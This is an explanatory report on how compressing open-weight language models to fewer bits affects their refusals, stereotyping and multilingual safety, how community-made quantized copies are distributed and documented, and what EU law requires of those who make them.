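QuantiBias does test this. In one of its two tests, a model continues an article that opens with a stereotype. AI judges then label the continuation, for example as an endorsement, or as a rebuttal if it challenges, corrects or declines the stereotype. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight precisions and Gemma-4-31B at six, and measured bits per weight from the model files because their precision labels can mislead. The study also covers Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developer trained from Qwen.

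At full precision, 85.6% of Qwen's answers rebutted the stereotype and 7.8% endorsed it. For Gemma, the figures were 63.4% and 28.2%. The table gives the change from these baselines in percentage points.

| Model and bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 5.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 2.8 | −24.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen, 2.3 | −53.7 | +0.3 | Fell by less than 3 |
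| Bonsai (from Qwen), 1.1 | −28.4 | +20.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemma, 4.0 | +4.4 | −1.5 | Not tested |
| Gemma, 2.2 | −27.6 | +16.9 | −5.7 |

Compression to as few as 4 bits made no material difference. At 2.8 bits and below, every build rebutted the stereotype much less often. Bonsai would have passed a refusal test because it still refused 98.8% of harmful requests, but it endorsed the stereotype in more than a quarter of its articles.

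Ferrara cautions that bias does not reliably rise with compression. The two smallest Qwen builds gave fewer rebuttals mainly because, in 26% and 53% of their answers, they repeated the opening they had been given and stopped. Their endorsements hardly changed. Gemma's endorsements rose by 16.9 points according to one judge but only 5.0 according to the other. Only Bonsai showed a large increase according to both judges, and it is a retrained model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about rounding.

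In the other QuantiBias test, models write advice, stories and posts about social groups in eight languages. No compressed build showed a clear rise of 3 points or more in stereotyped answers. But both original models already endorsed stereotypes in about 30% of their answers, even though they refused about 99% of harmful requests. A refusal test is therefore a poor guide to stereotyping at any precision, and anyone who finds stereotypes in a compressed build needs the original model's score to tell whether compression caused them.

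Reasoning made more difference on this test than 4-bit quantization did. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its endorsements fell by 9.5 to 15.1 points, depending on the build. Switching reasoning off to save money could therefore affect stereotyping more than quantizing the model to 4 bits.

### Requests in other languages

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested safety in other languages, using a benchmark with the same kinds of harmful request in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of replies that their judge rated safe.

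| Model and language | Full precision | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
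| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

Quantization lowered the share of safe responses in Korean and Arabic every time, but in English the drop was clear only for Llama. Testing the GPTQ build of Qwen only in English would have shown no problem, even though its share fell nine points in Arabic. With two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), the share stayed within four points of full precision for every model and language.

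English-heavy calibration text could explain the pattern, which resembles Marie and Fujita's results for translation, but Al Hakim and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also had a separate category for nonsensical replies, so part of each fall in safe replies may be due to garbled text rather than harmful help. For Llama, the gap between languages was a much bigger problem than compression, since the full-precision model already gave safe replies to only 15% of the Korean requests.

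### Why the results disagree

Chen and colleagues and Al Hakim and colleagues both tested Gemma 7B after compressing it with 4-bit AWQ, but got different results. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model became 5.7 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to obey harmful requests. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell by 0.7 points on one set of requests and rose by 2.6 on another. The model size and general compression method were the same, so the remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the judges and the details of how each team compressed the model.

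Agnihotri and colleagues found that the plain 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B agreed to 53.7% of deceptive tasks, up from 42.7%, while its compliance on the refusal test rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. Many of the deceptive tasks are morally grey, so they suggest that compression does more damage where the right answer is subtle. With 300 prompts in each test, the rise in deception is about 2.7 standard errors, but the rise in compliance is about 1.4 and could easily be due to chance.

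According to Al Hakim and colleagues' review of earlier work, the quantized models in Belkhiter and colleagues' study resisted jailbreaks transferred from other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to direct attacks. An attack tuned to one set of weights may work less well after rounding changes them. A developer could therefore report that quantization improved or harmed safety, depending on which attacks the test included.

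Kadadekar found that a check for typical refusal phrases and an AI judge differed by 65 points on how often one build of Mistral 7B refused. Judges are particularly unreliable on broken models. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant to Gemma 7B, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the automatic classifiers recorded a 100% attack success rate on both English tests. The researchers left this build out of their analysis.

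Agnihotri and colleagues saw a milder case in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. At 4 bits, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of its replies that were repetitive also rose, from 3% to 42%, and its score on a coding test fell from 41% to 9%. Anyone who tries such a build will probably notice that it works badly, so it is a less serious safety problem than a fluent build that has stopped refusing. In QuantiBias, one judge at first counted 68 answers from a single build as endorsements of a stereotype when they only repeated the prompt.

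**Ways of measuring bias.** Some tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a neutral one, while others examine the text it writes. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both and describes measures based on written text as generally more reliable. Two of Al Hakim and colleagues' bias tests rely on probabilities. Their overall fairness score fell under every compression method for Gemma and Llama, but rose under many for Qwen. Another study in their review found that Llama 2 was at least as fair at 4 bits as at full precision.

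A model can give different answers to the same request without any change to its weights. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying on 5.1% of prompts at a temperature of 0 and on 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Comparing one answer from each build will therefore show changes that compression didn't cause. Ferrara allowed for this and found that Qwen's 4- to 8-bit builds changed whether any of five answers endorsed a stereotype on 9% to 13% of the prompts, about as often as repeated runs of one build would.

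Compression seems to affect the safety behaviour of small models most, and Kharinaev and colleagues also found that larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods. But this trend isn't strong enough to show that a particular compressed model is safe. In Kadadekar's study, Mistral 7B refused less often after compression with AWQ and GPTQ, and Ferrara cites work by Kaya that traces refusal changes at 4 bits to the specific rounding error, not just the number of bits. Most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about compressed versions of the strongest models.

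### Repairing a compressed model

Chen and colleagues' repair method, Q-resafe, gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. It adjusts only the weights that matter most for safety. For a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, this cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. When the team adjusted only the top 20% of the weights, the repair took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%.

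The repair's main advantage is speed. Standard preference training made another 4-bit build equally safe (2.4%), but it took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2. The repair was less complete for builds whose training data had included harmful examples. In the worst case, attack success stayed 13.6 points above the original model's.

A team can also protect the important weights during compression. Al Hakim and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly it affected fairness and safety compared with general ability, then kept the top 60% at 16 bits and stored the rest at 4. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which saves only 30% of the original memory, compared with 75% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. When they protected only 20% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, the compressed model still complied with fewer harmful English requests than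 the original, but it scored 2.7 points lower on SafetyBench.

The 60% version did surprisingly well in other languages. Llama's share of safe replies rose from 15.2% at full precision to 66.1% in Korean, and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic. To produce such gains, the method must have changed the model's behaviour rather than only preserving it. It may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind, which the safety tests wouldn't reveal because they contain no harmless requests in Korean or Arabic.

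Wee and colleagues changed the goal of quantization. Their method keeps the compressed model close to the safety-trained original and pushes it away from the version from before that training, concentrating on the words where those two versions differ most. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method, which recovers about half of the loss. On Qwen2 7B, the gain was only 0.3 points.

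The method takes about 26 minutes instead of 22 for Llama 2 7B, and the finished model runs no slower. But it needs the weights from before safety training as well as the final ones, so outsiders can use it only if the developer has released both.

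## Compressed copies made by the open-weight community

People who run an open-weight model on a laptop often use a file that the model's developer neither made nor tested. Developers usually publish the weights at 16 bits each on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million public models. Volunteers and companies then quantize the weights to fewer bits and upload their own copies, often as GGUF files for llama.cpp. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) says these intermediaries shape a meaningful share of what typical users can run.

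### From the developer to the laptop

Publishers quickly release many compressed copies of a popular model. By 26 April 2026, seven publishers had uploaded at least 87 compressed builds of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026), published that day, ranked these 87 builds by how closely they matched the original. The largest sets came from two volunteers, bartowski (26 builds) and mradermacher (23), and from the company Unsloth (21).

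Other people then make copies of the copies. The three builds in enginetown's *Qwen3.6-27B-Calibrated* started from Unsloth's 8-bit version, so enginetown was rounding weights that had already been rounded once. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google. If Unsloth's conversion damaged a model's refusals, many later models could inherit the damage.

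Hardware companies also pass the copies on. Dell's catalogue of models for its workstations includes Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF*, with the claim that multi-token prediction (MTP) makes it 1.5 to 2 times faster "with no accuracy loss". MTP is a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens. The claim therefore applies only to the speed-up, but a customer could easily think it also covers the quantization.

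| Step | Who could test | What they have published |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | The developer | Tests of the original, usually at 16 bits |
| Hosting | Hugging Face | A page template in which the sections on risks are optional |
| Conversion | Unsloth, bartowski, mradermacher and others | File sizes and, in some cases, how closely a build matches the original |
| Distribution | Dell and makers of desktop software | Compatible hardware and instructions |
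| Outside testing | Hobbyists and academics | Closeness to the original for many builds, safety results for a few |

The developer is best placed to test the copies, because it already has the safety tests and the original model's answers for comparison. But it can't know in advance which copies will become popular. A converter knows how it made each file, but may be one person working unpaid. If bartowski put 500 harmful requests to each of the 26 Qwen builds, somebody would have to judge 13,000 answers for a single model. Hugging Face can see which copies people download, so it could most easily pick out the few worth testing.

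### How many copies exist

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of compressed copies of open-weight models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including which were quantized from others, but gives no total for the quantized models. In one of its examples, an IBM Granite 3.1 model had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models.

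Hugging Face has no single marker for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open models and their derivatives but leaves GGUF copies out of its derivative count. Counting model pages would also understate the number of builds, since one page can hold more than 20.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had annotators describe 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since June 2020. Quantized models accounted for 1.1% of the downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, up to August.

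Longpre and colleagues also found that, among models less than a year old, the publisher with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for the desktop program LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the leading developer. The repackager's share is higher than the 12.2% for all quantized models because the two figures come from different samples. Counting only recent models excludes old ones that automated software keeps downloading without anyone using them. Both samples include image generators and search tools, so quantized copies probably make up a larger share of downloads among chat models.

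Some models are downloaded more often in compressed form than in their original form. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on releases from June and July, counted 1.14 million downloads in 30 days for the coding model Ornith-1.0-35B and another 1.79 million for its compressed GGUF version. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of users, because one person may download several files and a company may download one file to serve thousands of customers. Still, anyone who tested only the 16-bit Ornith would have tested the version with fewer downloads.

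### What a "4-bit" label leaves out

Files from different publishers are rarely identical, even when they have the same model name and precision label. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF pages in August 2026. At least two independent publishers offered copies of 61 of the 100 most popular models. The paper also compared 738 groups of copies that different publishers had made from the same model with the same quantization setting. In 724 of these groups (98.1%), the publishers had no file in common.

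Some of these differences are trivial, such as the order of the descriptive data at the start of the file. Wang and Buyya compared 42 pairs of files for small models, of up to about a billion parameters. In 19 pairs, at least 90% of the file's one-megabyte pieces were identical. In the other 23, the two publishers had used different calibration text, or only one had used any, and at most 41.8% of the pieces matched. Even in those 23, among the parts that could be lined up, the typical pair had 81% of its bytes in common and only 5.8% of the bits differed.

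Nobody has shown whether differences of that size affect refusals. Kaya's study gives some reason to think they could, because it traced changes in refusals to the specific rounding error.

The labels are also inaccurate about how many bits a build uses per weight. Ferrara measured this by dividing the size of the stored weights by the number of weights.

| Build | Bits in the label | Bits measured | Times smaller than 16-bit |
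|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 5.24 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 4.90 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.79 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.22 | 7.2 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1 | 1.13 | 14.2 |

Every build stores 11% to 40% more bits than its label suggests, so the labels exaggerate the compression. Ferrara's article in Tech Policy Press wrongly states that labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14". Those numbers probably came from the last column of the table, which shows the total compression from 16 bits (to 5.24 at one end and 1.13 at the other), not the error in the labels. A regulator who relied on the article would think that a "4-bit" build might have about one bit per weight, when it has about five.

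The makers of these builds use the extra bits to keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In the "2-bit" build of Qwen, the largest group of weights has 2.14 bits per weight, the attention weights (which let the model relate words to one another) have 3.55, and the final layer has 4.53. The mix of precisions varies between models and publishers, which is why the same "2-bit" recipe gave Qwen a quarter more bits per weight than Gemma.

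Anyone can do a rough version of this check by multiplying a file's size in bytes by eight and dividing by the number of weights. mradermacher's *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF* lists an IQ2_XXS file of 8.5 GB, which is about 2.5 bits per weight, compared with 2.79 for the UD-IQ2_XXS build that Ferrara measured. The smallest file on the page, IQ1_S, is 7.2 GB, or about 2.1 bits per weight. A user who had read that safety behaviour often degrades below 3 bits would be right to worry about all three builds.

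### What the model pages report

Apparently no one knows how many quantized copies come with their own safety test. Several studies have counted safety information on Hugging Face pages, but none separates out the quantized copies or checks whether anyone ran the reported tests on the build being offered.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the pages of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed a varied sample of 100 pages. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier, much larger survey.

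| Source | Pages or models | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Survey cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | Information about bias | 18% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | Any model page text at all | 67% |

The highest figure is the easiest to mistake for evidence of safety testing. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain only a general warning, for example that the model may generate harmful content, and describe no test. A quantized copy would also count as having safety information in a keyword search if its publisher had pasted in the original model's page. Popularity does not help identify well-documented models, because the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation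 in how much safety vocabulary a page contained.

Other derivative models are thinly documented too. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's page was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had pages whose wording showed that software had generated the text, and those were fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), not quantized copies. Many people fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so this evidence suggests that the community documents capability gains no more carefully than efficiency changes.

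### Four copies of one model

A small audit of Qwen3.6-27B shows what publishers do check. It covers the copies by Unsloth, enginetown and mradermacher, and one other, *Qwen3.6-27B-TQ3_4S* (2026).

| Copy | Information about quality | Safety test found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | Link to Unsloth's own quantization benchmarks | None |
| mradermacher | File sizes, with notes such as "for the desperate" on the smallest | None |
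| enginetown | Closeness to the source on general, code, maths and tool-calling prompts | None |
| *Qwen3.6-27B-TQ3_4S* | Local validation on a consumer graphics card | None |

For safety, all four copies count as untested by their publishers, so there is no testing lag to calculate.

The sample is small, with four pages for one model, and was not chosen at random or by download rank. The audit covers the descriptions on the pages but not everything they link to, so a publisher may have reported a safety test elsewhere. The copies' dates are also uncertain. The benchmark of 26 April shows that Unsloth and mradermacher had uploaded builds by then, but publishers sometimes replace their files. A log from the security firm Palo Alto Networks records bartowski uploading a 2-bit build of the related Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 20 May, but that may not have been the first version.

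At least one outsider, Ferrara, has tested builds of this kind. The Qwen builds Ferrara tested were probably Unsloth's, since their names include "UD", Unsloth's label for its Dynamic format. If they were among the 21 files that Unsloth had uploaded by 26 April, they went at least two months without a published safety test before Ferrara's paper appeared in July 2026. But Ferrara also tested the 16-bit original in that paper, and Chae and colleagues found that pages for Qwen models tend to contain few safety terms. Unless someone had published an earlier safety test of the original, it went without one for at least as long as its compressed copies did.

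### Why closeness to the original isn't a safety test

The measure that oobabooga and enginetown used is called KL divergence. At each position in a text, the original model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the copy gives it a probability q. The divergence at that position is

the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p ÷ q),

which is zero if the two models agree exactly. The tester averages it over a long text.

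This is a better measure than a benchmark score because it detects changes that don't alter the final answer, but it can still miss a change in refusals. Suppose the original begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, and the copy only 50% of the time. The divergence at the first word of the reply is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37, which is large. But oobabooga's sample has about 250,000 tokens, so 25 such words would add less than 0.00004 to the average. The sample may not contain even 25, since it consists of code, chat, tool use, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents.

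Perplexity, the other common check, has the same weakness. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, 8-bit compression changed the perplexity of all three models by less than 0.2%, but 0.1% to 0.9% of the answers that had been free of stereotypes became stereotyped. These changes are small and may not matter much at 8 bits.

With little extra work, a publisher who already measures divergence on code and maths prompts could add a set of harmful requests and report the divergence on those separately. This would show which builds should be tested properly, though not whether the change had made the model safer or less safe.

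### Copies made by the developer

Some developers compress their own models, so they can test the version people run instead of assuming that results from a larger version carry over. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with most of its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and ran its evaluations at that precision. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported the benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking from the 4-bit version it released.

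Other developers compressed their models after release. Meta published quantized versions of its two smallest Llama 3.2 models in October 2024, a month after the originals, and said it had applied the same quality and safety requirements to them. Google released 4-bit builds of Gemma 3 in April 2025, also about a month after the originals, and reported how well the builds preserved the model's ability to predict text. Both companies trained the models to tolerate rounding, which should preserve behaviour better than rounding a finished model.

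Developers now release compressed copies of their own models more often. In the four weeks that *Four weeks of open weights* covers, Thinking Machines released its 952-billion-parameter model Inkling in both a 16-bit version and NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Tencent published official GGUF builds of its Hy3 model within 11 days of the model's release. The popular GGUF version of Ornith was also official.

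Developers who compress a model don't have to test the copy's safety. Prism ML promotes Bonsai-27B as keeping about 90% of the 16-bit model's benchmark scores at 1.125 bits per weight, and people downloaded it 633,000 times in its first weeks. An outsider, Ferrara, found that it endorsed stereotypes far more often than the Qwen model it came from. Even when a developer carefully tests a 4-bit release, the results no longer apply once a volunteer converts that release to 2 bits to fit a smaller computer.

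### Whether testing the copies would do any good

Testing compressed copies would be largely wasted effort against deliberate misuse, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training. A little fine-tuning removes a model's refusals more reliably than rounding does, and people have already uploaded models with the refusals removed. To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, it is more useful to know what a model can do after an attacker has trained it, which OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss.

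The objection doesn't apply to people who chose a compressed file because it fitted on their computer and never meant to remove safeguards. Someone who talks to a model about self-harm, or a small firm that uses one to answer customers, is relying on the behaviour that the developer trained into it. That behaviour may be the only protection on a laptop, where usually no provider is running filters around the model. Attackers also have no particular reason to make a model more prone to stereotypes or less safe in Korean, so their ability to do so is little evidence of whether compression has had those effects.

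How much these users would gain from refusal tests depends on the build. For 4-bit copies of mid-sized models, tests in English would mostly confirm that nothing had changed. Tests are more likely to find a problem in very small models, in builds below 3 bits, and in languages other than English. mradermacher labels the smallest files "for the desperate", but this is a warning about quality, and users couldn't learn from it that a fluent model might have stopped refusing harmful requests.

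Testing a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face could cover a large share of downloads. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues had annotated made up 49.6% of all downloads over about five years. The tests would have to come quickly, though. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so results published two months after release would reach most people after they had downloaded the model and, in many cases, moved on to another.

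## What the law requires when a model is made cheaper

People who compress somebody else's open-weight model almost never have a legal duty to test the result. For most models, the original developer has no duty to run safety tests either. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Whether these laws require a test of a cheaper version depends on whether they cover the original, whether the cheaper version counts as a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether the change calls for a fresh assessment.

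### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. The provider must keep technical documents that include the results of its evaluations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties don't require any particular safety test, and a provider that releases the weights under a free licence can usually skip the technical documents.

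Safety testing becomes compulsory at a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The provider must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the European Commission doesn't accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

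For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

For a model with 405 billion weights trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the higher threshold. A model with 27 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on about that much text, EU law presumes no systemic risk. Unless the model qualifies on its capabilities or impact, neither Alibaba nor the publishers of the compressed copies have to test it for safety.

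These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's published Q&A, its guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

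### When a cheaper version is still the same model

Under the European Commission's definition, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main training that gives it its general abilities, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. A developer that quantizes its own flagship therefore hasn't created a new model and doesn't have to notify the Commission again. Its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk lasts for the model's whole life, so it also covers the quantized version.

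Distilled models are harder to classify. The guidelines mention that distillation, like quantization, makes it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. A small "student" model trained from scratch on the answers of a large "teacher" has arguably had its own pre-training run, which would make it a new model. On a broader reading, the student is a later development of the teacher, and the same duties apply to both. The Commission's rules for counting compute allow for both possibilities.

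If the student is a new model, the next step is to work out its training compute. Suppose a lab has the 405-billion-weight model write 3 trillion tokens and trains a student with 8 billion weights on them. Training the student takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Writing text takes about two operations per weight for each token, instead of the six for training, so the teacher's share is

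2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the lab keeps the text private, both amounts count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. They total 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, so the student is a general-purpose model but the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't count. If it did, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold.

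Small choices by the lab can change this result, so the developers of two students with the same size and ability could have different legal duties. The computation used to generate text counts even if the lab discards the text, so if the teacher generated 15 trillion tokens and the lab kept the best 3 trillion, the total would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the threshold. If the lab published the text, it wouldn't have to count the computation used to generate it. The lab would probably have to count the teacher's training if the student started from a pruned copy of the teacher's weights, because the guidelines include the computation behind any weights that a developer reuses.

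*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls it a "distillation loophole" when developers count the compute used to train a student model but not the compute used to train its teacher. The paper criticises accounting recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing this. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also leave out the teacher's training.

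### Who answers for someone else's compressed copy

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. For the 405-billion-weight model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Quantization uses far less than that. A common calibration sample has 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total. The model only has to read them, which takes

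2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 262,144 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

This is about 60 million times less than the one-third threshold. The better methods use more computation to choose the rounding, but even if that took a thousand times as much as the reading, the total would still be tens of thousands of times too small. A modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

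A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 million times the compute used in the calibration run.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Reading calibration text to quantize the 405-billion-weight model | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| EU threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
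| Training the 8-billion-weight student | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| The same, with the teacher's writing included | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| One-third line for modifying the 405-billion-weight model | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the 405-billion-weight model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| California and New York threshold | 10²⁶ |

The Commission accepts that few modifications cross the one-third threshold today and expects the rule to matter more as modifiers use more computation. An unpaid volunteer may also fall outside the Act because its definition of supply on the market requires commercial activity.

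The Commission justifies the line partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is fair to expect for quantization, since any developer that releases a popular open-weight model knows people will compress it within days. But it helps users only if the original model is above the systemic-risk threshold, because nobody is responsible for safety-testing models below it.

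### What triggers a new assessment

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign its safety chapter to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" during the model's life.

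Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. The code's suggestions include training compute, elapsed time, user access and inference compute. A cheaper model could easily meet a trigger based on user access, for example by becoming the default for free users, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did. But the code doesn't require any particular trigger, so a developer could choose only ones that respond to gains in capability, as the labs' voluntary policies mostly do.

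The developer must also keep a report on each model up to date for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must update the report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, which might come from extra training, new tools or more inference compute. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

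Those are all typical ways of making a model stronger. A Pro mode increases inference compute almost by definition, so if it materially changes what the model can do, the developer has to assess it before launch. A quantized build or a lower reasoning effort requires an update only if the developer has grounds to think that it undermines the safety case, and a developer that hasn't tested the build may have no such grounds. Elsewhere, the code lists rapid inference, running many copies in parallel, and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk that a developer is supposed to consider when it assesses a model.

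These rules do little to shorten the testing lag that outsiders see. Developers send their reports to the AI Office, which can agree to accept the full version up to 15 business days late if the developer supplies an interim one. The developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI could therefore have sent the AI Office a complete assessment of GPT-5.4 Pro without showing anything to the researchers who complained about the model's missing safety tests.

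### Lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer" models

The code somewhat reduces a developer's obligations when a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's models. In its example, a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus (the largest) is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the others.

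Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for each systemic risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

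The developer must still assess the new model itself and explain to the AI Office how it meets the conditions. But it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, update the report every six months or publish a summary. If the reference model later no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

This is a legal form of the weaker-model argument, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It works reasonably well for capabilities, because a developer has to run some tests on a model before relying on another model's results. For refusals, much depends on how "known" is interpreted. One of the quantized Llama models that Kadadekar tested lost most of its refusals while its writing improved. A developer that ran only capability benchmarks on such a build might not know of any difference. But the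 code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and several studies have now found that models can lose refusals after compression, so a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

OpenAI's recent model families show how the conditions might apply. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests, which favours lighter treatment, but it runs without Sol's activation classifiers. To qualify, OpenAI would have to show that the missing safeguard doesn't materially raise the risk. GPT-6 Sol slightly outscored the stronger GPT-6 Astra on one biology test, so OpenAI would have to treat that increase as minor for GPT-6 Sol to qualify.

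A reference model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 need not have gone through the full assessment. The developer only has to know the model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A cheaper model's status could therefore be based on an older flagship that had never met the code's standard.

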